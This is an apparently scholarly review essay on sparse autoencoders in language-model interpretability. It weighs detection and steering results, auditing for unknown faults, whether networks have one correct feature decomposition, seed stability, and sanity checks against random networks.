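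Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe latents whose detection and steering results agree with each other but not with the label. They studied Llama 3.1 8B using SAEs with about 32,000 latents per layer. One latent for coffee worked as its label suggested. It was active on texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Another latent, labelled "references to coffee", was active on any word that contained "coff". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent seems to represent the letters "coff", which would explain both results.

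These are selected examples with no comparison to other methods, so we can't tell from them how common such latents are. They do show that steering may disappoint because a latent has the wrong label rather than because it suits a different purpose.

Feature splitting causes a further problem for steering. If an SAE has several latents for toxic language, steering with only one may leave out much of the effect. Methods that steer with many latents usually rank them by how differently they behave on wanted and unwanted texts, and use the top 100 or so. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some random draws steered better than the original top 100. They then changed the selection to include latents with directions similar to those of each high-ranking latent. This improved the average in all 24 comparisons, but by less than two percentage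 points in 19 of them.

These small gains suggest that steering with a group of split latents can work better than steering with any one of them. Leask and colleagues advise fitting the dictionary size to the task, which is consistent with this result, but an engineer can also keep the large dictionary and combine its latents.

### Finding concepts that nobody had listed

Detection and steering both start with a chosen concept. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains the negative results. When the concept is known, a researcher can collect examples and train a probe on the full activations, whereas an SAE's reconstruction has lost some information. A researcher looking for candidate concepts has no examples to collect, but an SAE can supply a list of candidates. It succeeds if some of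 them are both new and informative.

Their main example is work by Rajiv Movva and colleagues on news headlines. They trained an SAE on lists of numbers that represent whole headlines, selected the latents that predicted how many readers engaged with each headline, and then had a language model label them. The SAE's concepts included protests, economic inequality and "how to" questions. A researcher who started with a hypothesis, such as that negative headlines attract readers, might never have tested these concepts.

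This result supports using SAEs to find hypotheses, but it does not explain a language model. Here the SAE describes texts to help explain what readers do, so its latents could be useful even if no model used them to produce an output.

In one dataset that Kantamneni and colleagues used to test detection, the task was to tell text by ChatGPT from text by people. A single latent did this fairly well (0.82), but it was mostly active on punctuation. The researchers found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while people's more often ended in a space, so a classifier could succeed on this dataset without recognising anything about the writing.

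The other dataset contained sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to activate on ungrammatical sentences, including some labeled "grammatical". Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. On sentences with disputed labels, this latent matched the majority more often than an ordinary classifier did, probably because the SAE was trained without the labels and so hadn't learned their mistakes.

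In both cases, the researchers later got the same insight from an ordinary classifier. That weakens the case for SAEs, though a flaw is easier to find once one knows what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that SAEs may have an advantage because a classifier gives one direction for the whole task, while an SAE can separate several properties that contribute to it.

The grammar example also shows that the best feature can change with the question. For the disputed sentences, asking which ones the linguists accepted gives a different answer from asking which ones are grammatical. A classifier that has learned the linguists' errors is better for identifying the sentences they accepted, and the latent is better for identifying the grammatical ones.

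### Tracing how the model computed an output

Someone tracing a computation wants to know which internal steps led from the input to the output. Peng and colleagues count this as another case of discovering unknown concepts. They cite work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who asked what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem, or while adding two numbers. The concepts Lindsey's team found included "rabbit" and "something that ends in 'it'", which would help a model plan a rhyme, and two-digit numbers between 10 and 20.

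A latent counts as a step in the computation only if it is active at the right moment and passes a causal test. Even then, Joshi and colleagues warn against calling it *the* mechanism. If changing a group of components changes the output, the group is sufficient to shift the behaviour, but the model may have other ways to produce the same result.

AxBench doesn't test tracing, and its two scores are a poor substitute. Arad and colleagues found that latents in the middle layers tended to have low input *and* output scores. These latents would look useless for detecting or producing particular words, but an intermediate step might look exactly like that. (Their scores only consider lists of single tokens, so a low score may also mean that the list describes the latent badly.)

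Suppose a model continues "The keys on the table" with "are" in three steps. An early latent activates on the word "keys", a middle one represents that the subject is plural, and a late one makes "are" more likely. The first latent is best for finding texts about keys, and the last is best for making the model write "are". A researcher who wants to explain how "keys" led to "are" needs all three. Which latents are useful depends on the task, but people with these different goals can still agree on the chain of steps.

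### Different explanations or different tools

The experiments leave little doubt that usefulness depends on the task, but some of the differences have nothing to do with explanation, because a method can be the best at a task without explaining the model. Prompting was the best steering method in AxBench, but an instruction to write about baseball does not explain how the model follows it. The word-counting method detects concepts without referring to the model at all.

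Other differences do concern the model, but they arise because the tasks depend on different facts about it. Detection depends on what makes a latent active, while steering depends on what happens when someone changes it. Both are properties of the same latent, so it can score high on one and low on the other, and both scores are true whatever task someone has in mind.

Detection and steering don't always need different directions. In AxBench, one method that trained a single direction for both tasks came third at detection and, at steering, beat every other method that uses a direction. If the two tasks inherently required different features, this method should have done much worse at one of them.

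Joshi and colleagues suggest another way to understand the differences, which is that tasks vary in how precisely one has to know the model's features. Suppose that a network stores three colours and three shapes, and let h be a list of their strengths. Mixing the entries with any invertible matrix A gives a new list, Ah. A linear classifier w that works on the original list has an exact equivalent for the mixed one, because

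w·h = (wA⁻¹)·(Ah).

Someone who only wants to detect blue things can therefore use either list. Steering the model to change an object's colour but not its shape also requires separating the colours from the shapes, although the colours can still be mixed with each other. Editing one piece of knowledge may require separating every entry from the others.

Joshi and colleagues note that the list that keeps every entry separate is also good enough for the two less demanding tasks. On this view, the right features are the same for every task, and an easy task can be done despite more mistakes about them. The argument depends on there being a correct list, which is a separate question about networks.

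The two invented latents for baseball come closest to a case in which the purpose changes the ranking but not the question. Suppose two people both ask which latent detects baseball. One runs an archive and doesn't want to miss any posts about baseball, so she prefers the first latent, which catches 99% of them. The other automatically deletes such posts and needs to avoid false alarms, so he prefers the second, which catches only 60% but raises fewer false alarms. They can agree on everything about the model and still choose different detectors, because their purposes determine how they weigh missed posts against false alarms.

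None of the experiments supports the strong thesis that people's interests determine which answers are correct. Each experiment scored all the methods on a task against the same standard, so it could hardly have supported that thesis.

### Judging methods by proxy tasks

After the negative results on detection and steering, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority, according to Peng and colleagues. Later in 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed a "pragmatic" approach to interpretability in general. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should start from an ultimate goal and choose *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on which success would bring the goal closer. They should then judge a method by its performance on those tasks rather than by internal measures, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations.

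SAEs had been improving on reconstruction for years. The study of 113 datasets, of which Nanda was the senior author, tested whether this also made them better at a practical task, classification. Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, newer ones gave slightly better classifiers, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance.

Joshi and colleagues agree that internal measures are unreliable, but reply that success on a proxy may be too. A proxy supports conclusions about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy and fail at the goal. In one of the 113 datasets, for example, the task was to tell whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room", and a single latent scored 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, it scored 0.64, because it was not active on the French phrase. The English test could not distinguish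 a latent for living rooms from a latent for the English words.

Joshi and colleagues call this a failure of identification, because the evidence fitted more than one account of what the latent represents and the researchers had not ruled out the wrong one. They recommend stating which quantity is of interest, which interventions would measure it, and which accounts cannot be distinguished using the evidence. Researchers could then predict where a method might fail before anyone relies on it.

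A supporter of proxy tasks can answer that a proxy task exposed the problem. Nobody needed a theory of identification to try the sentences in French, and anyone who cares about French can add it to the test. The same experiments are also evidence against requiring identification. On eight datasets with changed inputs, ordinary classifiers often generalized better than SAE classifiers, although nobody had identified which of the model's features the ordinary classifiers used.

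The reply is strongest where the real conditions are hard to test. A company can test a translation tool in every language its customers use, but it can't easily test how a model will behave in a rare emergency. It has to infer that behavior from the cases it has tested, which requires some reason to think that the relevant steps in the model stay the same. Causal analysis can make that reason explicit, but it relies on assumptions about the untested cases, which may also be wrong.

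The two sides disagree much more about what evidence researchers should demand of a method than about what makes an explanation correct. A researcher can choose projects by their practical results and still think that the living-room latent represents an English phrase, regardless of what anyone uses the latent for.

### Audits for unknown faults

The advice to choose features to suit the task doesn't much help an auditor looking for anything wrong with a model. The auditor can't collect examples of an unknown fault to train a probe, and doesn't know whether the fault concerns a broad topic or a particular string of characters. In van Fraassen's terms, the auditor has no why-question yet, because the auditor has no fact to explain and nothing to contrast it with.

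This makes an SAE's list of candidates more attractive than it is for known concepts. The dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT shows on a small scale how an audit could work. The researchers noticed the punctuation, which they had not suspected in advance, because of a latent. They could then ask whether the two kinds of text end differently and answer that by counting the final characters, without an SAE. An auditor can similarly use latents to find a question worth asking and then use whichever method answers it best.

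An auditor also doesn't have to choose a single dictionary. A broad latent for base64 in one might reveal that a model treats all encoded text oddly, and a narrow latent in another might reveal odd behavior that occurs only when the text encodes English. Searching both takes more work, but the findings don't conflict.

A larger search produces more false leads. Suppose an auditor tests 131,000 latents for a link with bad behaviour, using a test that wrongly reports a link 1% of the time. Even if none of the latents is related to the behaviour, the test will flag about 1,310. Retesting those on new texts leaves about 13, few enough to examine individually by changing each latent and watching the output.

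Missed faults are a more serious problem. SAE training rewards a latent in proportion to how often it improves the reconstruction, so a latent for something in one text in a million is rewarded 10,000 times less than an equally helpful latent for something in one text in a hundred. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly expect SAEs to favour common topics. An ordinary user may never notice that rare latents are missing, but a hidden fault could easily be rare. Auditors therefore have a reason to prefer very large dictionaries, or SAEs trained on unusual texts, even though dictionary size hardly affected the detection of ordinary concepts.

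A wrong label can also hide a fault that the dictionary contains. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out places in Italy almost perfectly (0.989), but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who searched the labels for "Italy" would have missed it. It is safer to search by activity and effects first and read the labels afterwards.

The choice of texts also limits an audit. If every angry message in the sample is about politics, a latent for anger looks just like a latent for politics. Joshi and colleagues recommend data in which such properties vary separately. Auditors can't vary everything, but they can cover several languages, formats and subjects before they know what fault they will find.

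The auditor's case counts against the view that a purpose determines which features are correct, because the full stops made the dataset too easy before anyone was trying to find out about them. Whether people call this a fault does depend on their interests. A teacher who wants to catch students using ChatGPT would call it one, since a student can delete a full stop, but someone sorting a fixed archive might welcome the shortcut.

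## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

Joshi and colleagues assumed that a network has a correct list of features when they argued that one list could serve every task. Realists about features agree, and think researchers can be right or wrong about that list, just as chemists can be about the structure of a molecule. Pluralists think that a network can have several good decompositions, and that nothing in the network makes one of them the true one. Both sides can accept that people's interests determine which questions they ask, but they disagree about whether the network has just one set of parts for answering a given question.

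### The ur-explanation

Realists start from a strong position because researchers can record every activation exactly, repeat any run and change any number inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a network that does well on new data must have learned regularities in its training data. Someone who has recorded a pendulum's position thousands of times can replace the list with an equation and a starting position. Similarly, training gives a network internal structure that takes fewer bits to describe than the data did. They call the idealised explanation of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure its *ur-explanation*, from the German prefix meaning "original". They call an explanation faithful if it matches the ur-explanation step by step.

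To show that networks have ur-explanations, they adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which they take from Hilary Putnam. Putnam held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. The adapted argument applies this idea twice:

1. Trained networks make accurate predictions about data they have never received.
2. This would be a miracle if their representations and computations did not correspond, at least roughly, to things and laws in the world that produced the data.
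3. An explanation of their success that needs no miracle is better than one that does.
4. So these networks contain representations of real things, and an ur-explanation built from them.
5. Suppose that a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations at each layer, and that interventions confirm that these activations work as representations.
6. It would be another miracle if this explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation.
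7. So it probably does match.

The summary of the argument then adds that ur-explanations are unique, but none of the premises is about uniqueness. A network's success is evidence that it has got something right, and two different descriptions may both capture it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) mention a case from physics in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Lagrange's and Hamilton's versions of classical mechanics treat different quantities as basic but make identical predictions, so the success of one is no evidence against the other. Similarly, in the network with three colours and three shapes, the six separate latents and the nine combined ones both predict every activation perfectly.

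A realist could fill the gap by adding the premise that whenever two explanations of a network differ, some new input or intervention will show which is right. The premise holds for the colours and shapes, because a new combination would favour the separate latents. Experiments on actual networks can help to show whether it holds in general.

### Convergence between models

Another argument for realism is that separately trained networks seem to learn the same things. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the *universality* hypothesis, that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The matching latents for Arabic script in two small language models are an example. If the hypothesis is right, the features are unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

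A larger body of evidence comes from comparing which inputs different models represent as similar. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate that began in 2024 with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one processes images and another text. Its supporters used captioned images to compare vision models with language models. For each image, they found the few other images with the closest activations in a vision model. They then did the same for its caption in a language model. The overlap between the two sets of neighbours grew as the models became more capable.

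Later studies drew narrower conclusions. One adjusted the scores for the similarity that randomly paired inputs would produce. After this correction, the number of shared neighbours still grew, but most of the increase in a global measure of similarity disappeared. Another study found that the overlap fell sharply when the test set was much larger.

Shi, Han and colleagues argue that such results conflict less than they seem to, because the measures test different kinds of similarity. Suppose the distances from "dog" to "wolf", "cat" and "car" are 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 1, 2 and 30 in another. The nearest neighbours are the same in both models, but the distances differ. The collapse on large test sets is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest items out of a million are much closer than the ten nearest out of a thousand. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion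 to the test set, the overlap stayed nearly stable in some of the comparisons. The correction may also have removed the global trend. For the LLaMA-1 language models, it turned a rising trend (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85), apparently because it used the highest score over all pairs of layers, which chance inflates more in some models than in others. Shi, Han and colleagues conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

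Even complete convergence of this kind would not single out one decomposition as correct. The most demanding criterion in the debate is that two models agree on every distance between inputs, but those distances do not depend on how the activations are decomposed. The six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries rebuild the same activations, so they give the same distances. If two models agreed on all distances, a decomposition that was right for one would carry over to the other, but we could not tell from the agreement which decomposition that was.

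Matching individual features between models is more direct evidence, because it compares the parts themselves. But this evidence may be skewed, because researchers notice and report the features that match. Also, some of the best examples, such as edge detectors in vision models, are close to the mathematically ideal way to summarise a small patch of an image. Different networks would probably learn them even if their features for objects such as dogs and trees were quite different.

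Critics also point out that most of these models learn from text and photographs that people made, so their agreement may reflect human culture and instruments rather than the structure of reality. This is a good objection to the "Platonic" conclusion about reality, but a much weaker one against realism about networks. If every network trained on human text developed a feature for Arabic, that feature would still belong to those networks, whatever a network trained on different data learned.

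### The strong feature hypothesis

Realism about explanations is easily confused with a more specific claim, which critics call the *strong feature hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, everything a network represents is a direction in its activation space, and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. A complete list of features would then completely describe the network. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) recounts that many researchers hope to make such a list and use it to check a model's safety, for example whether it will ever lie. That plan relies on the strong hypothesis. There is good evidence for a weaker hypothesis, that networks represent *many* features as directions, but it doesn't imply the strong one.

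Critics of the strong hypothesis can accept that every direction has a role and still doubt that each has a meaning of its own. A program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count, but the count corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had a direction for such a count, people could understand that direction only by understanding the procedure that used it.

A network may also behave in accordance with a rule without having a feature that represents it. Daniel Dennett argued that knowledge can be tacit in this way. A chess program might always move its knights correctly because of many small circuits, none of which represents the rule, so a list of its features would leave the rule out.

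A feature may also leave the interesting part unexplained. For example, saying that a network has an Arabic feature doesn't adequately explain how it recognises Arabic. The network may just check for letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it may also respond to grammar, and the label would be the same in both cases.

These objections are mostly based on possibilities rather than findings, so they don't refute the strong hypothesis. But they show that it needs more support than a collection of clear examples, which is mostly what researchers have. They don't undermine the ur-explanation, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't assume that features are directions. The one true account of a network might consist largely of circuits, with features as by-products.

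### Pluralism about decompositions

Williams and colleagues reject the search for a single true decomposition of a network. They say the search rests on an unexamined assumption that one exists, and they find this assumption in papers containing phrases such as "the true, disentangled features" and "carving neural networks at their joints". The assumption affects how researchers interpret their results. For example, feature splitting looks like a failure of the method only if researchers expect one correct set of features.

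They prefer explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models that cut across each other and serve different aims. On this view, a decomposition is good if it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, whether or not it matches a unique "real" structure.

A realist can accept much of this. Explanations at different levels usually complement each other, and even descriptions that cut across each other may answer different questions. An anatomist may divide a body into regions and a physiologist may divide it into systems, such as the nerves and the blood vessels, and neither is wrong. Pluralism is a problem for realism only if two decompositions give conflicting answers to the same question and both meet every reasonable standard.

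Whether a decomposition meets these standards also depends on facts about the network. Someone who is wrong about the causes of an output doesn't understand them, and predictions and interventions can fail. Williams and colleagues allow that more than one decomposition may meet the standards, and leave open how many do, but they don't claim that all decompositions are equally good.

### Thousands of explanations for one behaviour

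Méloux and colleagues tried to count the correct explanations of a single network. They trained it to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search almost exhaustively. Every explanation had to cover the same behaviour and take the same form, a sequence of logic gates (such as AND and OR) with a place in the network for each gate. They counted two explanations as incompatible if the gates differed or if the same gates were in different places.

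They followed two common strategies, each with its own criteria:

- *Location first.* They removed parts of the network and kept every remaining circuit that still computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a gate, so that each gate's value followed from the gates before it. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in all.
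- *Algorithm first.* They proposed a sequence of gates and searched for neurons that could implement it. They then tested each match by swapping activations between runs, as in causal abstraction. They tried only two algorithms and accepted only perfect scores. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

A simpler invented network shows how one circuit can be interpreted in several ways. It has inputs a and b. Its first layer computes u = a + 2b and v = 2a + b. Its second layer computes p = (u + v)/3 and q = max(p − 1, 0). The output is p − 2q.

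| a | b | u | v | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The second layer is easy to read. If we count anything above zero as a 1, then p is "a or b", q is "a and b", and the output is "p but not q". The first layer is ambiguous. If u counts as a 1 from the value 1 upwards, it means "a or b". From 2 upwards it means "b", and at 3 it means "a and b". The same goes for v, with "a" in place of "b". Three combinations give the second layer the information it needs:

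- u is "a or b" and v is "a and b".
- u is "a and b" and v is "a or b".
- u is "b" and v is "a".

All three readings fit every row of the table. In the first two, the first layer computes the gates, while in the third it only passes on the inputs.

Interventions rule out all three readings. If a researcher copies u = 1 from the second row into the first, the output is 1/3, but the first reading predicts 1. Other swaps refute the other two. The neurons u and v are weighted sums that take four values each, and the readings tied only because they had to use zeros and ones. A realist can say the same about many of the 45,543 readings, which did not have to pass this kind of intervention test.

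The 85 circuits are also less of a problem than they seem, because the test shows only that each circuit is enough to compute XOR once the rest of the network is removed. It does not show which circuits the whole network relies on. Similarly, an aircraft with two engines may be able to fly on either one, but that doesn't make "it flies on the left engine" and "it flies on the right engine" competing correct descriptions of a normal flight.

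The 159 matches are harder for a realist to dismiss because they passed a test based on interventions. As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match under the second.

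It is unclear how many explanations to expect for language models, which have far more neurons but also perform far more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These results count against the view that naming a purpose is enough to settle which explanation is correct, because thousands of answers remained even though the purpose, the behaviour and the standards were all fixed. They are compatible with the weak thesis about purposes, which is only that the facts determine which answers are correct, and which allows more than one correct answer.

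Méloux and colleagues say that someone who wants only to predict or control a network can accept any explanation that allows it. That seems fine as long as nobody relies on the explanation beyond the tested cases. The three readings of the invented network give the same outputs for all four inputs but make different predictions about interventions, so someone who chose one for convenience could wrongly predict the effect of changing the network. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since several may be equally simple, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and showing that the parts it excludes make no difference.

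### The same data with a different random seed

SAEs allow a similar test on real language models. An SAE's training starts from random numbers set by a "seed". If SAEs find the features that a model really has, then SAEs trained with different seeds should find mostly the same features.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents across the two SAEs to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% were shared. For two SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

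The unshared latents were less interpretable on average, but some had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

A realist can reply that the differences between seeds may come from SAE training. Paulo and Belrose note that the training objective has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves), so different seeds can reach different ones even if one dictionary is best. Overlap also depends on the method. It was higher with more training, smaller dictionaries or the older ReLU design, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs found that over 90% of latents were shared.

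Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a similar one, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of latents were *stable*, with a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were *unstable*, with a match in 5% or fewer. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

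Removing a set of stable latents harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, so unstable latents responded to spelling rather than meaning more often than stable ones did.

They also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Language models could still write convincing labels for the latents, but a much smaller share of the latents was stable. This is good evidence that stability reflects something GPT-2 learned, because regularities in the text alone did not produce it.

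### Where single latents differ but the space recurs

The most useful result for realists concerns the unstable latents. Their directions differed from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same *subspace*, or part of the activation space. An example in three dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose that one SAE has latents along the three axes:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another has latents in these directions:

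(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

The two sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest similarity between a latent in the first set and one in the second is 2/3, or about 0.67. No latent therefore has a match at a threshold of 0.7.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could explain instability by generating artificial activations from 100 known features. Eighty had their own directions, while the other twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly from every seed. Latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs partly recovered the plane itself. The researchers had chosen the features themselves, so the result shows that latents can fail to recur even when a correct list of features exists. A further analysis partly recovered the twenty features by grouping the examples on which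 only one unstable latent was active.

Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanism may not account for every unstable latent in GPT-2. The shared subspace is also large, with an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for stable latents. Two subspaces that each fill more than half of a space must overlap, so part of the agreement between seeds is automatic. But the main directions of one seed's subspace described the other seeds' subspaces almost as well as those subspaces' own main directions did, which is harder to explain by size.

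*PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar contrast in networks trained to solve physics equations. Latents from SAEs trained with different seeds matched poorly, with an average similarity of about 0.35, but the measured localisation of causal effects was stable across networks trained from different seeds.

Even if the latents aren't unique, then, there could still be a fact about the network at a coarser level. Philosophers of science have defended a similar position about theories. Culcu (2025) explains in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* that John Worrall distinguished a theory's mathematical structure from the entities it posits. When scientists replace a theory, they often abandon the entities, but the structure tends to survive. Structural realists hold that science discovers the structure. A structural realist about GPT-2 could say that the subspace is real and that the individual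 unstable latents are one SAE's way of dividing it up.

The retreat leaves someone who wanted a list of features with a region of activation space that has no single meaning to check. It may also be premature, because GPT-2's later layers might respond to particular directions within the subspace. Those directions would then be better candidates for its features than the ones that any given seed happened to produce. Researchers could look for them by changing the activations in many directions inside the subspace and comparing the effects. If no direction stood out, the choice between the two sets of latents above would be a matter of convention, like the choice of axes on a map.

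## Readable features the model does not use, and used features people cannot read

A network may have several good decompositions, but some decompositions are bad for any purpose. A decomposition can fit the activations and have clearly labelled features that the network does not use. A network can also rely on features that nobody can interpret. Both cases help test the proposal that, whatever the purpose of the explanation, a feature explains a model's behaviour only if it affects that behaviour.

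### Fifty variables and a giraffe

In a thought experiment used by interpretability researchers, a model draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers, for properties such as furriness, size and tail length. Its next thirty layers draw the picture from these numbers alone. The researchers argue that an SAE trained on the later layers would give a misleading account of those layers.

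Suppose people ask the model to draw a thousand different animals. As with the blue squares, sparsity favours one latent per combination over one per variable, so the SAE is likely to find latents such as "giraffe" and "elephant". A larger dictionary may add "fat giraffe". These labels are accurate, since the giraffe latent is active exactly when the model is drawing a giraffe.

But the later layers compute with the fifty variables, none of which stands for a kind of animal. For example, neck length, size and furriness might be 9, 8 and 2 for a giraffe and 1, 9 and 1 for an elephant. A researcher who sets them to 9, 1 and 9 will get a small, furry animal with a long neck, even if nobody has asked for one before. You could predict this drawing from an account of the fifty variables, but not from a list of familiar animals. The latents describe which combinations of the variables are common,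 which depends mostly on what people ask for.

The example also shows a weakness of causal tests. Adding the giraffe latent's direction to the activations moves the fifty numbers towards the giraffe's values and makes the drawing more like a giraffe. The latent therefore passes a steering test, even though the later layers have no variable for giraffes.

One reply is that language models do many different tasks, which limits how many latents an SAE can use for each. Suppose a model does a thousand tasks, each with its own fifty variables. One latent per variable takes 50,000 latents, while a thousand specific latents per task take a million. A dictionary of 65,000 latents has room only for the first option. This is a good reason to expect fewer "giraffes" in practice, but it is less reassuring for dictionaries with a million latents.

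### Readable latents in untrained networks

A thought experiment doesn't show how often real SAEs go wrong in this way, but it does raise the question of whether the usual measures of SAE quality would detect such failures. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested those measures on networks that had learned nothing. They made several random versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that no latent could match anything in the text.

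The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model label them. The language model then received passages with certain words marked, and had to predict from the label whether those were the words that activated the latent. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. For the control, the labels worked little better than guessing. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random networks.

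In trained networks, latents in later layers tended to be active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random networks, latents at every depth were active on only one or a few tokens. This helps explain the good scores. A random network still turns the same token into the same numbers every time, so a latent for the word "Paris" can correctly describe its activations without being evidence that the network has learned anything.

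Heap and colleagues also mention contrary results. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and the gap in Heap and colleagues' experiments was also wider for small models. In a study of networks that play chess, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues could tell GPT-2 from a random version by how many latents recurred across seeds. So the problem is with particular scores, and other tests can do better.

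### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three handicapped versions. In one, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, the encoder directions did. In the third, which they call "soft-frozen", the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The paper's headline figures are close:

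| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from a latent's label | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last measure is causal. Researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

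The near-matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, whose latents can still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304-dimensional activation space, even the closest of 74,000 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09 to a given feature. When the decoder directions could not move at all, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6.

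At one level of sparsity, an SAE with a fully frozen decoder still detected concepts as accurately as the ordinary SAE, with a score of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues think that having tens of thousands of latents can inflate this score, because some will match a concept by chance. Freezing the encoder makes it largely random when each latent is active, but about 30% of latents still had a label accuracy above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

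They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, all four explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. So even when a correct list of features exists, good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found it.

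Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a final judgment on SAEs. They propose requiring new designs to clearly outperform the random versions.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. It had tested a very large number of places without allowing for the matches that would arise by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, and proposes a statistical remedy:

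1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as how accurately a probe reads some property from the activations.
2. Make B random versions of the network, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights.
3. Apply the same method to each of them and record its score.
4. Calculate p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

A small p means random networks rarely do so well. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

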